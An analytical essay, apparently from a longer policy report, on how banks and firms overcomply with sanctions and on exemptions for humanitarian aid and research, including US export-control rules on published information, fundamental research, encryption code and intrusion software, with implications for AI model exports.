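The best-documented refusal is by the Swedish company Mölnlycke, which stopped supplying Iran after the sanctions returned. Many Iranian patients with epidermolysis bullosa, a rare disease that makes skin blister and tear easily, had used the company's foam dressing, Mepilex. An Iranian legal group complained to the Swedish body that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and Mölnlycke had to explain its decision.

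According to the Swedish National Contact Point's *Iranian Center for International Criminal Law and Mölnlycke Health Care* (2021), Mölnlycke's board had decided to do no business with Iran while US and UN sanctions were in force, even under an exemption. The company said it included exempt sales because the threat of secondary sanctions made it impossible in practice to find a bank that would handle the money. It also argued that nothing obliges a firm to sell in a particular market. The Swedish body decided not to examine the case further, but advised the company to be more open about how it had weighed the consequences.

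Mölnlycke disputed that its withdrawal had caused patients' suffering or deaths. Its dressings relieve the wounds but don't cure the disease, and other products exist. The complaint had acknowledged that Iran makes alternatives but said they work less well. A court in Tehran later ordered the US government to pay more than $6.7 billion to about 300 plaintiffs, according to AP, but that judgment adds little to the medical evidence. In 2020, UNICEF arranged a shipment of Mepilex worth 1 million euros, so the dressings could evidently reach Iran if a large UN agency acted as an intermediary.

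Trade figures seem to show a much smaller problem. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank that favors sanctions on Iran, compared the European Union's exports to Iran in 2018 and 2019. Total exports fell by almost half, from 8.9 billion euros to 4.5 billion, but exports of medicine fell by only about 5 percent, from 738 million to 698 million. Medicine would have fallen as far as everything else if every bank had refused every payment, so the exemption must have been working for most sales by value. The Iranian government helped by giving importers of medicine priority access to its scarce dollars.

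But the figures measure spending in euros, which doesn't show how much medicine patients could get. Bourse & Bazaar's *Why Iran Pays More for Each Kilogram of European Medicine* (2019) argues that the steady total hid higher prices and an unreliable supply. If the price per kilogram had risen by a fifth, for example, a 5 percent fall in spending would mean a 21 percent fall in quantity. The price per kilogram can also rise because a country buys more specialized drugs, so this measure isn't conclusive either.

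A national total can also miss severe shortages of particular drugs. Iranian officials say the country makes 97 percent of the medicine it uses. The imported 3 percent made up about 30 percent of the market's value in 2018 and was mostly for rare diseases or cancer. If a few hundred patients lost the only product that works for them, the trade figures might not visibly change.

### Banks that drop aid groups

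When a bank drops a whole category of customers to avoid risk, regulators call it de-risking. Charities are a common target because they work in the countries banks consider most dangerous.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has studied the problem several times. For *Humanitarian Assistance* (2018), GAO asked the organizations running 18 selected American aid projects about their banks. Organizations on seven projects described problems such as late or refused transfers. One said this had harmed its project, and two more said it could. A later GAO study found a higher rate in Venezuela, where all nine organizations carrying out US government aid projects had seen banks close their accounts or reject or delay their transactions over sanctions, according to *GAO report shows US sanctions impact humanitarian assistance* (Welsh, 2021).

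Neither study used a random sample, and both covered organizations that receive US government money. These groups can show a bank that the government supports their work, which a small local charity can't do. ODI, a London research institute, finds that de-risking affects local groups most, especially Muslim charities and groups led by women. GAO's numbers therefore probably understate how often aid groups have trouble with banks.

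Sanctions are not the only reason banks delay payments. Treasury officials told GAO that banks do so in all conflict zones, even those without a US sanctions program, because they also have to look for money laundering and terrorist financing. An exemption from sanctions does not remove those duties. The Norwegian Refugee Council, however, blamed US sanctions for its difficulties in Iran. By August 2019, it had searched for a year without finding a bank that would transfer money from donor governments for its work with Afghan refugees.

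Banks have also been closing the accounts they hold for other banks. *A Private-Sector Perspective* cites payment data showing that the number of these correspondent accounts fell by 20 percent worldwide between 2011 and 2018. It also cites a 2024 analysis of how 17 European economies fared after the US government began emphasizing criminal prosecutions for sanctions violations in 2014. In countries where banks lost many correspondent accounts, export growth fell by about 8 percentage points and import growth by as much as 24. Most of the firms that lost trade had presumably never dealt with anyone under sanctions.

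### Websites that block a whole country

Refusing a customer is even easier for an internet company, which can block a country with a few lines of code. In *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in Cuba. They asked ten Cuban internet users which sites they couldn't reach, added those sites to a list of the world's most popular ones, and tried to open all 10,093 from a home connection in Cuba. To separate sites that refuse Cuban visitors from sites that Cuba censors, they then traced where each failed connection broke off.

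They found 546 sites that blocked Cuba, or about 5 percent, including Spotify and the email service MailChimp. Of these, 88 percent gave visitors no useful explanation. A Havana artist told TIME in 2021 that he sometimes couldn't tell whether a block came from his own government or from abroad.

OFAC has had a general license for internet communication in Cuba since 2010, and it also covers some paid services. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) concludes that websites restrict risky countries voluntarily because applying sanctions to digital services is complicated. This is probably true of many of the 546 sites that blocked Cuba. But the measurements don't show why a site blocked the country, and some sites may sell things that the embargo forbids or may have been concerned about fraud. The team also tested from only one connection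 in Cuba.

Some payment companies' terms bar customers whom the law allows them to serve. *A Private-Sector Perspective* describes one US company that bars customers in 30 "sanctioned" countries and regions, and another that bars 42 territories. Only seven places on each list were under embargoes that would forbid the service. One of the others was Ethiopia, a country of about 120 million people, where OFAC had listed three people and two organizations. The chapter's author thinks most such lists come from confusing an embargo on a country with sanctions on named people in it. A competent lawyer could quickly correct this mistake, so these companies evidently don't expect to earn much in the countries they bar.

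*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) notes that companies regularly keep restrictions in place after governments lift sanctions. Before removing a block, someone has to check that doing so is now legal, and the company may gain little from the effort.

### What else could explain the shortages

Iranian patients could have gone without medicine even if banks had processed every payment the law allowed. Sanctions cut Iran's income from oil, so the country had fewer dollars and euros to spend on imports. In 2018 the Iranian government sold dollars to importers of essential goods at 42,000 rials each, when the market price was around 116,000. Some importers of health products didn't qualify for the subsidized rate and had to buy dollars from registered brokers at a rate between the two. This harm came from the sanctions themselves, not from overcompliance, and a perfect exemption for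 medicine would not have prevented it.

Iran's own institutions were also at fault. Iranian media reported that well-connected businesses had misused subsidized dollars. In interviews for *Challenge of Politico-Economic Sanctions on Pharmaceutical Procurement in Iran*, people who worked in the drug supply blamed blocked bank transfers, but one said that the money for medicine was stuck with insolvent health insurers. Replacing a lost product also takes time, because Iran's drug regulator needs several months to approve a new medicine, according to the review *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians' Right to Health*. The review also reports that under the earlier sanctions, imports of medicine from the United States and Europe fell by 30 to 46 percent in 2011 and 2012, and Iran turned to China and India for substitutes that were often of lower quality.

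Some refusals that looked like overcompliance were required by law. In November 2018, the Treasury added at least 37 Iranian banks to its main sanctions list. In September 2019, it sanctioned Iran's central bank under its counterterrorism powers. A former OFAC official cited by Human Rights Watch said, in effect, that humanitarian trade could no longer involve the central bank. A foreign bank that then refused a payment through it was obeying the rules. The general license for medicine also left out some vaccines and medical devices. Between October 2014 and September 2016, American exporters filed 1,246 applications to send medical equipment to Iran, and OFAC granted 499.

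The period after the nuclear agreement with Iran gives a cleaner test. In January 2016, the United States lifted most of its secondary sanctions, so European banks could deal with Iran as long as they kept the payments out of the American financial system. That May, Secretary of State John Kerry met executives of major European banks to encourage them to do so, but few did. A lack of foreign currency doesn't explain their refusal well, because Iran could sell its oil again by then. The banking industry had recently paid more than $15 billion in penalties. Some banks' settlements also barred them from taking on risky new customers, so not every refusal was voluntary.

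Afghanistan is a similar case, but the effect of firms' refusals is harder to isolate there. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, US sanctions applied to the Taliban, not to the whole country, yet banks and suppliers cited the sanctions when refusing to serve aid groups. OFAC issued several general licenses over the following months, and some firms still refused. The United States had also frozen the Afghan central bank's foreign assets, which would have caused a shortage of dollars whatever the banks did.

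Statistical studies measure all of these causes together. Miromanova (2024) studied medical trade and death rates across countries and found that sanctions, especially American ones, reduce exports of medical goods to the countries they target. Death rates also rose, particularly among women with HIV or AIDS. The most damaging measures were blockades, partial embargoes and the end of foreign aid. These are government decisions, and the loss of aid would do harm even if no firm overcomplied. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality* lists three ways in which sanctions can damage health: they can reduce a government's revenue, reduce its foreign currency, and create real or perceived barriers for aid groups. Better exemptions would mainly help by reducing the barriers for aid groups.

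There is good evidence that overcompliance stops particular sales and payments, because companies and banks have said so in writing and some relented under pressure. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the total harm it causes. In Iran, it was probably a smaller cause than the collapse of the currency for most patients, but the main cause for those who depended on a single foreign product.

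### Do governments want firms to overcomply?

Some critics believe the US government keeps its rules vague on purpose. If firms refuse more business than the law requires, the target suffers more, and the government can still point to its exemptions. Secondary sanctions work partly this way, since they are meant to make foreign firms cut ties that US law doesn't directly forbid.

Some supporters of sanctions think overcompliance is useful. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, has argued that broad embargoes work better than targeted sanctions because they leave no room for creative interpretation. He called the Treasury's explanations "little more than roadmaps for sanctions violators to follow." Verdier is more cautious and thinks officials may reasonably accept some vagueness because Iran, Russia and North Korea would exploit precise rules. Lawyers and consultants also earn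 more when rules are vague, and officials may respond to them without quite realizing it. On this view, governments tolerate overcompliance without having planned it.

American officials have sometimes sounded as if they wanted firms to refuse lawful business. In February 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told CBS that things were "much worse for the Iranian people" under the sanctions, and that this would lead them to rise up. That October, the Treasury accused Iran of abusing "so-called humanitarian trade" and told companies to investigate their Iranian customers in great detail. Pompeo was talking about economic hardship in general, and Iran may well have abused the humanitarian exemption. But a bank lawyer who read both statements would have been unlikely to advise taking on more Iranian payments.

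Smith and Poplin disagree that overcompliance serves the government. Smith was a senior adviser at OFAC, so he knows the agency well but also has a reason to defend it. They write that the government didn't foresee how far firms would go, and that overcompliance weakens sanctions as a bargaining tool. A government imposes sanctions to win concessions, and it has to be able to offer relief in return. If banks stay away after the sanctions end, as they did from Iran in 2016, relief is worth less and the next target has less reason to make a deal. Overcompliance also pushes ordinary trade toward smugglers and informal money dealers, whom the Treasury can't easily monitor.

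Officials have also tried to reduce overcompliance. In January 2023, Reinsch observed in *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much* that Treasury officials who had once toured the world pressing banks to comply were now touring it to tell them not to overcomply. In December 2022, OFAC had issued humanitarian licenses across many programs and told banks that they could normally rely on the information they already had. These efforts suggest that OFAC did not want banks to refuse aid payments.

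Whether officials want banks to stay afraid of legal business probably varies by administration and by sanctions program. A government that wants more pressure can withdraw a permission, as OFAC did in August 2026 when it suspended five Iran licenses. It can't do that so easily with food and medicine, because Congress has restricted new sanctions on them. Officials who want more pressure therefore have the most to gain from banks' fear when the trade is in those goods.

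## What has persuaded firms to use exemptions

A firm serves a customer if its margin exceeds the cost of checking plus the expected penalty. Governments have mostly tried to reduce the cost of checking and the expected penalty. Guidance and official assurances lower how likely the firm thinks a violation is, a uniform exemption makes checking cheaper, and a safe harbor would cut the penalty. Governments have done much less to raise the margin, although the Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking called profitability the main reason banks drop customers.

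Most of the evidence on what followed comes from aid groups, which want to keep their exemptions. Banks publish little about the payments they refuse.

### Guidance and comfort letters

In 2020, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau and the federal bank regulators told banks that charities as a whole are not an unacceptable risk. In 2021, the regulators rewrote the chapter on nonprofits in the manual that bank examiners use, because the old text had implied that all nonprofits were high-risk customers. In February 2023, OFAC published guidance on the humanitarian licenses it had issued two months earlier.

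The Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, asked 20 nonprofits and 11 banks and funders about the results of the licenses and guidance in late 2025 for its *Shadow Report Submission to Financial Action Task Force*. Three of the nonprofits said their access to financial services had improved as a result, seven had noticed no change, and ten were unsure. The sample is too small to show how common improvement is, but if banks had greatly changed their behavior, more than three of the nonprofits would probably have noticed.

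Banks seem to worry more about compliance costs and inconsistent regulators than about unclear rules. Of the 11 banks and funders, seven named the cost of compliance as a main difficulty in serving nonprofits, six named inconsistent expectations from regulators, and only two named a lack of clear government guidance. One wrote that official statements had become friendlier but "in reality the environment has not changed," because examiners still demanded expensive controls and even questioned the source of a charity's funds when most of the money came from the US government. New guidance doesn't reduce such a bank's checking costs or its fear of a bad examination.

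Guidance can still persuade a firm if someone takes it to the person who decides. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* describes a bank that held up an aid group's payments to Yemen. The group's staff met the bank's head of compliance and went through the UN exemption and OFAC's licenses, and the bank then released the money. An aid group can do this with its own bank, but it often has no contact with the correspondent banks that also handle the payment.

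A comfort letter is a government's written assurance to a particular firm that it will not take enforcement action over specified dealings. It should reassure a compliance officer more than general guidance does, because it names the firm. Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, still listed such letters as something governments could offer banks that serve aid groups, so there is little evidence of their effect. The closest test is a Swiss payment channel for Iran, in which the US Treasury gave assurances for individual transactions.

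### Payment channels for Iran

The Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement opened in February 2020. An exporter of food, medicine or medical equipment and its bank tell the Swiss economic affairs office, SECO, what they plan to sell to Iran and who their partners there are. SECO checks the information and passes it to the US Treasury, which assures the bank that the payment complies with American law. Companies based in Switzerland could join even if Americans owned them, according to the U.S. Treasury's *United States and Switzerland Finalize the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement* (2020).

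The channel began with a pilot payment of 2.3 million euros for cancer drugs. By late 2023 it had handled only five more transactions, for a total of 5.1 million euros, according to SECO figures in Swissinfo's *Afghanistan*. The European Leadership Network puts Switzerland's drug exports to Iran in 2019 at just over 150 million francs. In more than three years, the channel therefore carried about 3 percent of the value of the drugs Switzerland had sold to Iran in 2019 without it.

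The assurances brought the risk of a violation close to zero, but the disclosures made checking more expensive and the timing depended on Washington. The Swiss foreign minister, quoted by Crisis Group, complained that the channel "hasn't been used enough" because transfers of funds still needed approval. Iran was also short of funds at the Swiss bank central to the scheme, where the European Leadership Network estimated its deposits at roughly 150 million francs, and it was reluctant to spend them. Some exporters may not have needed the channel, since they could still use the ordinary exemptions.

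France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 with a similar purpose. It was meant to offset European companies' claims and debts in trade with Iran, so that no money had to cross the border. It completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in early 2020, and its ten shareholder governments voted to dissolve it in March 2023. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking every later proposal and reports strong demand from European exporters. The shareholder governments had an obvious interest in blaming Iran. If that explanation is right, INSTEX failed because it also needed the Iranian government's agreement, which the firm's calculation leaves out.

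### The same exemption in every program

A bank that sends money to Yemen may have to comply with UN, American and European sanctions at once. If each has a differently worded exemption, the bank's lawyers have to study each one. Using the same text everywhere reduces this work, and the humanitarian exemption in Security Council Resolution 2664 gave governments a text to copy. By November 2024, the European Union had put humanitarian exemptions into 34 of its 41 sanctions programs, 31 of them in the resolution's exact words. Switzerland extended its own humanitarian exemptions in August 2025, partly to give aid groups more clarity, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Sanctions* (2025).

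The best-known figures on what followed the resolution come from the Norwegian Refugee Council. Within nine months of the resolution's adoption in December 2022, banks were investigating 40 percent fewer of the council's payments. By November 2023, however, the council was reporting that de-risking had risen by 300 percent. If both figures refer to the same count, and the council measured the rise from the lower level, every 100 investigations fell to 60 and then rose to 240.

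CSIS connects the rise with new outbreaks of conflict, and describes how banks delayed payments to Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 7. Debarre also suspects that some correspondent banks contributed. Either way, banks became more afraid even though the exemption was still in force and had not changed. The earlier fall is just as hard to attribute, because OFAC had also issued new licenses and guidance in those months.

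Aid groups told Debarre about other improvements. Money-transfer companies in Libya and northwest Syria began to serve groups they had refused. In Yemen, one organization found it easier to hire medicine suppliers and transporters. Another signed a grant for work in the Sahel, which it thought no donor would have offered without the exemption. Ireland and the United States led the negotiations on the resolution, and Ireland paid for Debarre's review.

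Later assessments are less favorable. A study for the Dutch foreign ministry found that banks were applying the exemption unevenly, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*. In the Charity & Security Network's survey, four of the 11 banks and funders had closed or restricted nonprofits' accounts or ended grants in the previous three years, nearly as long as the resolution had existed. Two had restored or expanded services. Some of this caution was new, since the US government began threatening nonprofits with terrorism investigations in 2025.

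British banks that drop charities cite the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing, which a sanctions exemption doesn't address. Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* describes a survey of Muslim-led charities in which 68 percent of respondents had trouble opening accounts and 42 percent had lost banking services entirely. OFAC's licenses likewise don't protect anyone from the American criminal law against supporting foreign terrorist organizations. The United States added drug cartels to its list of these organizations in 2025, so the problem now affects aid groups in Mexico too.

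### Emergency licenses for Afghanistan and Syria

After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, many donors stopped paying for Afghanistan's health services. In December the Security Council exempted humanitarian work from its sanctions on the Taliban, and OFAC issued a series of general licenses for aid, remittances and medicine. Debarre credits the UN exemption with enabling a Red Cross program that supported 33 hospitals serving 26 million people.

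Banks were slower to respond. The UN flew $1.8 billion in cash into the country in 2022, about $150 million a month, and another $880 million between January and mid-June 2023, about $160 million a month. The need for cash had not fallen a year and a half after the exemption. The freeze on the central bank's assets explains part of this, but the Norwegian Refugee Council concluded in March 2023 that international banks were still unwilling to process payments for medicine and that many companies misunderstood what the sanctions allowed.

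OFAC issued General License 23 for Syria on February 9, 2023, in response to the earthquakes three days earlier. The license permitted all transactions related to earthquake relief for 180 days, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Issues Syria General License 23 To Aid In Earthquake Disaster Relief* (2023). LexBlog considers the words "related to" notably broad, because OFAC usually permits only what is "ordinarily incident to" an activity. The license also let banks pass on relief payments from foreigners and allowed dealings with Syrian government bodies.

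Exemptions already covered much of the aid to Syria, and Al-Monitor (2023) describes OFAC's license as mainly a way to reassure banks and aid groups. The Charity & Security Network praised OFAC for acting before the UK and the EU, but noted that the critical first 72 hours for rescues had already passed.

The United States tried to prepare firms when it announced sanctions on Yemen's Houthis in January 2024. It delayed the sanctions by 30 days to put exemptions in place and speak to the companies that aid groups depend on.

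### Why temporary permissions attract few users

OFAC let General License 23 for Syria expire on August 8, 2023 and replaced it with updated guidance. The Charity & Security Network (2023) had warned that the expiry would make banks more reluctant to process relief payments. The EU had just extended its own exemption for Syria by six months. OFAC published no count of payments under the license, so it is hard to tell how much difference the expiry made.

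A bank might never have started handling earthquake payments because a 180-day license could end before it recovered its setup costs. Suppose it would spend $200,000 on legal advice, staff and screening, and earn $20,000 a month from the payments. It would need ten months to recover the cost, so a license of about six months would leave it $80,000 short. If the bank thought there was a 50% chance of a six-month renewal, its expected revenue would still be only $180,000. The main users of such a license are therefore probably banks that already send aid money to the country and have little to set up. An AI developer would face the same problem if it had to build identity checks for foreign researchers under a permission that might end in six months.

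The Security Council originally limited the exemption from its Islamic State and al-Qaida sanctions to two years, which created a similar problem. Debarre reports that the approaching end date of December 2024 discouraged companies and enforcement authorities from changing their procedures. One supplier for a future water project in Syria had made its contract conditional on the exemption.

Firms can take much longer than two years to change their habits. An aid organization told Debarre that the humanitarian exemption for Somalia, adopted in 2010, had only recently begun to change behavior as intended.

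### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a firm from penalties if it took specified steps. The software company that stood to earn $5,000 and feared a $10 million penalty could accept a risk of at most about 1 in 3,300. If a safe harbor capped the penalty at $1 million, the company could accept a risk of about 1 in 330. It would then expect a profit whether its true risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, so the difference would no longer matter much. Guidance can't make the exact risk matter less for a firm that has no way to estimate it.

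Debarre proposes safe harbors for banks that serve aid groups, with reduced penalties for accidental violations. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, complains that regulators' reassuring statements about risky customers come with no such protection. It adds that banks have paid hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars after failing to close risky accounts. Those cases concern money laundering, so a safe harbor from OFAC alone would not remove banks' fear of such penalties. There is no evidence from aid payments of how banks would respond to a safe harbor.

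### Does the money leak?

During the negotiations on Resolution 2664, some governments feared that a broad exemption would let aid reach Islamic State and al-Qaida. The Council therefore set the two-year limit and assigned a team of UN monitors to collect information on diversion of aid. Near the end of the two years, Debarre found that aid groups, governments and UN sanctions experts had reported no evidence that the exemption had led to diversion. They had not reported a significant increase in smaller, unavoidable payments to listed groups either.

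Aid groups have reason not to publicize their losses, but the governments that opposed a permanent exemption had a strong reason to report any they knew of, and the monitors had been told to look for them. This is still weaker evidence than an audit would provide. Debarre describes the aid sector's earlier attitude to such payments as "don't ask, don't tell," so there is no good record from before the exemption for comparison.

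Some money does reach sanctioned groups. In parts of Yemen and northwest Syria, an aid group can't run an office without paying these groups utility taxes, or income and social security taxes for its staff, according to Debarre's *One Year On* (Global Observatory, 2023). The exemption makes these payments legal. Its defenders accept them as a cost of working there and distinguish them from diversion, in which someone steals the aid or a sham charity collects it. Debarre gives no total for the payments.

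When banks refuse to handle money, it can also become harder to trace. At least three of the 20 nonprofits in the 2025 survey had turned to cash or informal money dealers because of financial restrictions. In Afghanistan, the exemption let some aid groups move limited sums back to banks, which keep records.

This is only partly reassuring for AI exports, because a tax paid to an armed group is a limited loss, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them repeatedly.

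### Which features go with use

The most reliable figures are for the payment channels, because governments counted the transactions. The Swiss channel handled six, and INSTEX handled one. Firms therefore seem to make little use of a permission if a government has to approve each payment. The evidence for this is moderate, since Iran's own conduct accounts for an unknown part of the low totals.

There is also moderate evidence that broad, uniformly worded exemptions help. Reports of payments, suppliers and grants from several countries mostly agree. But the reports come from organizations that wanted the exemption renewed, and the best-known improvement disappeared within a year.

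The evidence that it helps to explain an exemption directly to a bank is anecdotal but fairly convincing, because the bank in the Yemen case released the payments it had been holding. However, aid groups are less likely to talk about meetings that failed.

The case for permanent permissions rests on calculations about setup costs and on statements by aid groups and suppliers about end dates. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how banks handled payments under the Islamic State and al-Qaida exemption before and after the Security Council lifted its time limit in December 2024. Support from bank examiners may matter as much as any license, but the only evidence for this is a handful of survey answers. Safe harbors and stand-alone comfort letters remain untested for aid payments.

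## Exemptions for research and published knowledge

OFAC and BIS can withdraw a license, but sharing some kinds of knowledge doesn't require one. US export regulations don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research, which is roughly research that scientists normally publish. Under BIS's rules, people may share both with anyone without applying for a license, reporting or keeping records. These exclusions have no end date and apply even if the recipient is on BIS's Entity List, because that list restricts only items that the regulations cover.

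Research therefore already has the kind of broad, permanent exemption that aid groups wanted. Even so, publishers, security companies and conference organizers have stopped lawful work several times, sometimes because they needed to share knowledge before publishing it, which the exclusions cover less well, and sometimes because they misjudged which rules applied to them.

### Published information and fundamental research

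Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, information counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." It can be available in a library, on an open website or through a subscription that anyone can buy. An author may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign coauthors, editors, reviewers or conference organizers if she intends to make it public once it is accepted.

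A conference presentation counts as publication only if the conference is open. In the worked answers in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), BIS accepts a meeting that invites only leading researchers, as long as the organizers select them for their scientific competence and let them take notes. If the organizers ban note-taking, the conference is no longer open, and a speaker may need a license to present controlled technology.

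The exclusion for fundamental research protects results as soon as they arise, before publication. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community." The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. They can then discuss unpublished results with foreign colleagues, and BIS says this includes an Iranian expert or a visiting Chinese scientist. However, it advises American hosts to assume that someone will later question the visitor about anything of military value.

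BIS presumes that research at accredited American universities is fundamental, but a company's research can qualify too. If managers at an AI developer can block its safety team from publishing for commercial reasons, the team's results are subject to the regulations until the managers clear them for publication. After that, the team can discuss them with foreigners even before the paper appears.

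Because export controls exclude published information, a developer might need a license to send its model to one professor in Shanghai but not to post it on the internet for everyone. BIS explains the exclusion in its answer about patents, where it says it can't restrict access to something anyone can get from the public record.

BIS controls some published material because it is worried about publication itself. This includes some encryption software, and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS could also control the published weights of powerful AI models, but so far it has not, and its 2025 rule on model weights exempted published weights.

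### The directive behind the exclusion

The definition of fundamental research comes from the Cold War. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found that a great deal had leaked, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

President Reagan adopted a policy in line with that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the agency paying for it must classify the results, and is supposed to decide whether to do so before it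 awards the grant. Officials therefore can't leave a project unclassified and then quietly ask the scientists to keep foreigners away from it.

But the directive ends with an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," and export controls rest on a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon pointed to a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive also covers only federally funded research, so a university that studies AI models with a foundation's money gets its legal protection from the BIS regulation, which does not require federal funding.

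Later administrations kept the policy. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008 and again in May 2010, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2010) noted that nobody had explained why the second memo was necessary. The repeated reminders suggest that some officials were still trying to restrict unclassified research, though the memos don't identify any. BIS could narrow its own exclusion by changing the regulation, as it can with a license exception, but that would contradict a presidential policy in place since 1985.

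### A student, an open model and a secrecy agreement

Suppose a doctoral student from China at an American university downloads model weights that the developer has posted for anyone to use. She finds a way to bypass the model's safety training and writes a paper about it.

None of this needs a license from BIS, because the weights are published and her results come from fundamental research. She can discuss the results with her supervisor or with a friend in Beijing, and she can send the paper to a foreign conference and its reviewers. BIS does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination, so weights released under an ordinary open-source license still count as published. But if the developer gave the weights only to applicants it had approved, it has probably not published them.

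The developer reads her paper and offers her the weights of a model it has not released. Her findings can still be fundamental research, but the exclusion does not cover what the developer gives her. Giving her the weights in the United States could be a deemed export to China. In a similar case, where a company wants to share proprietary information with a university team, BIS tells the company to classify the information, ask about the nationality of everyone who will see it, and get any license it needs before sharing it.

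A developer may not need a license to share unpublished model weights with a researcher, since model weights no longer have their own export control category. But BIS can still tell a particular developer that it needs a license, or require one because of the recipient, use or destination. The developer therefore has to check those details before sharing the weights, which it doesn't have to do when the weights are public.

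Then the developer asks her to sign a secrecy agreement. Her research is still fundamental if she promises only to keep the weights secret and the developer reads her draft solely to check that she hasn't revealed them by accident. If the developer may also keep her findings as trade secrets, the findings become subject to the export regulations. BIS takes this view even when the developer would need her cooperation to withhold them.

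Universities may be stricter than BIS. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020), written for staff at a US national laboratory, warns that signing any confidentiality agreement related to research would make the research export controlled. That would rule out harmless agreements too. The laboratory's page *Fundamental Research Exclusion* adds that researchers lose the protection if they accept limits on the citizenship of the team. A developer that offers its weights to a university on condition that only Americans access them could bring the whole project under export control.

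The student could also lose some protection if she decides on her own to leave the most dangerous prompts out of her paper. BIS treats anything a researcher withholds over security concerns as subject to the regulations, although the rest of the paper stays free of them. A student who recklessly published every prompt would not lose protection this way.

If she instead agrees to wait 90 days while the developer fixes the flaw, her position is less clear. BIS allows a temporary delay to protect patent rights, but doesn't mention one for repairs. The prompts would be exempt again when the restriction ended. In the meantime, she might need to check the rules before showing them to a colleague abroad. She would seldom need a license, and some prompts may not count as "technology," which in export law means information needed to develop, make or use an item. But a university office that doesn't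 want to make that judgment could tell her to wait.

The exclusion never covers physical objects. In BIS's example, British and American scientists who study the Marburg virus together can exchange all their methods and results, but they need a license to send a sample. Similarly, AI researchers could publish a full description of how they trained a model on a cluster of advanced chips and still need a license to ship one of the chips. Neither exclusion binds OFAC, so the student's letter to a colleague in Iran may fall outside BIS's rules but still raise a question under sanctions.

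### Encryption source code

In the early 1990s, the US government treated most encryption software as a weapon. The State Department's Munitions List included software with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems." This definition covered both military code machines and a program that a mathematician had written to illustrate an idea.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and a paper explaining it. In June 1992, he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and it replied that he would need a license. The next year, he asked about each item separately, and the department classified even the paper as a defense article. After he sued in 1995, the department wrote that the paper had never needed a license and that it controlled only the code.

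The government moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, but withheld the usual exclusions from export controls. The regulation, which COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces for research universities, exempted publicly available software "except software controlled for EI [encryption items] reasons." Posting encryption code on a website therefore counted as exporting it, even though posting almost any other software would have made it exempt.

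Printed code remained exempt from export licensing. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post material from his course on computers and the law. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained working encryption code. He didn't post the programs, and he also sued. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, used the exemption to get its source code out of the country by printing it as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

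Courts gradually sided with the plaintiffs. A federal judge ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and 1997, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Before it did, the Commerce Department issued a new rule in January 2000 that let programmers post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for approval, if they emailed the government the web address. The correction came seven and a half years after Bernstein's first request. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code.

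Industry probably mattered at least as much as the courts, since American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that sold strong encryption freely. BIS kept the notice requirement much longer, dropping it in 2021 for code that uses standard cryptography. It still requires notice of published code that uses unpublished or homemade methods. BIS also still treats paper and electronic copies differently, so a book of encryption source code is outside the regulations, while the same code in electronic form has to meet extra conditions.

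The rulings might help a developer that wanted to publish a controlled AI model. But the Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read model weights the way programmers read source code, so a court might treat weights more like a machine.

### Intrusion software and the people who repair it

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of goods and technology to control. Each country then writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013, the group added tools for "intrusion software," hoping to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

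The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defenses, and then either take data or make a program run someone else's instructions. The group controlled the systems for producing, delivering or operating intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Defensive researchers work with the same technology. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to break in, and sends it to the company responsible for fixing the product. An explanation of how the exploit works could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Wassenaar's lists exempt public information, but a responsible researcher doesn't publish the flaw until the company has fixed it, so the exemption would protect her only once the information was no longer urgent.

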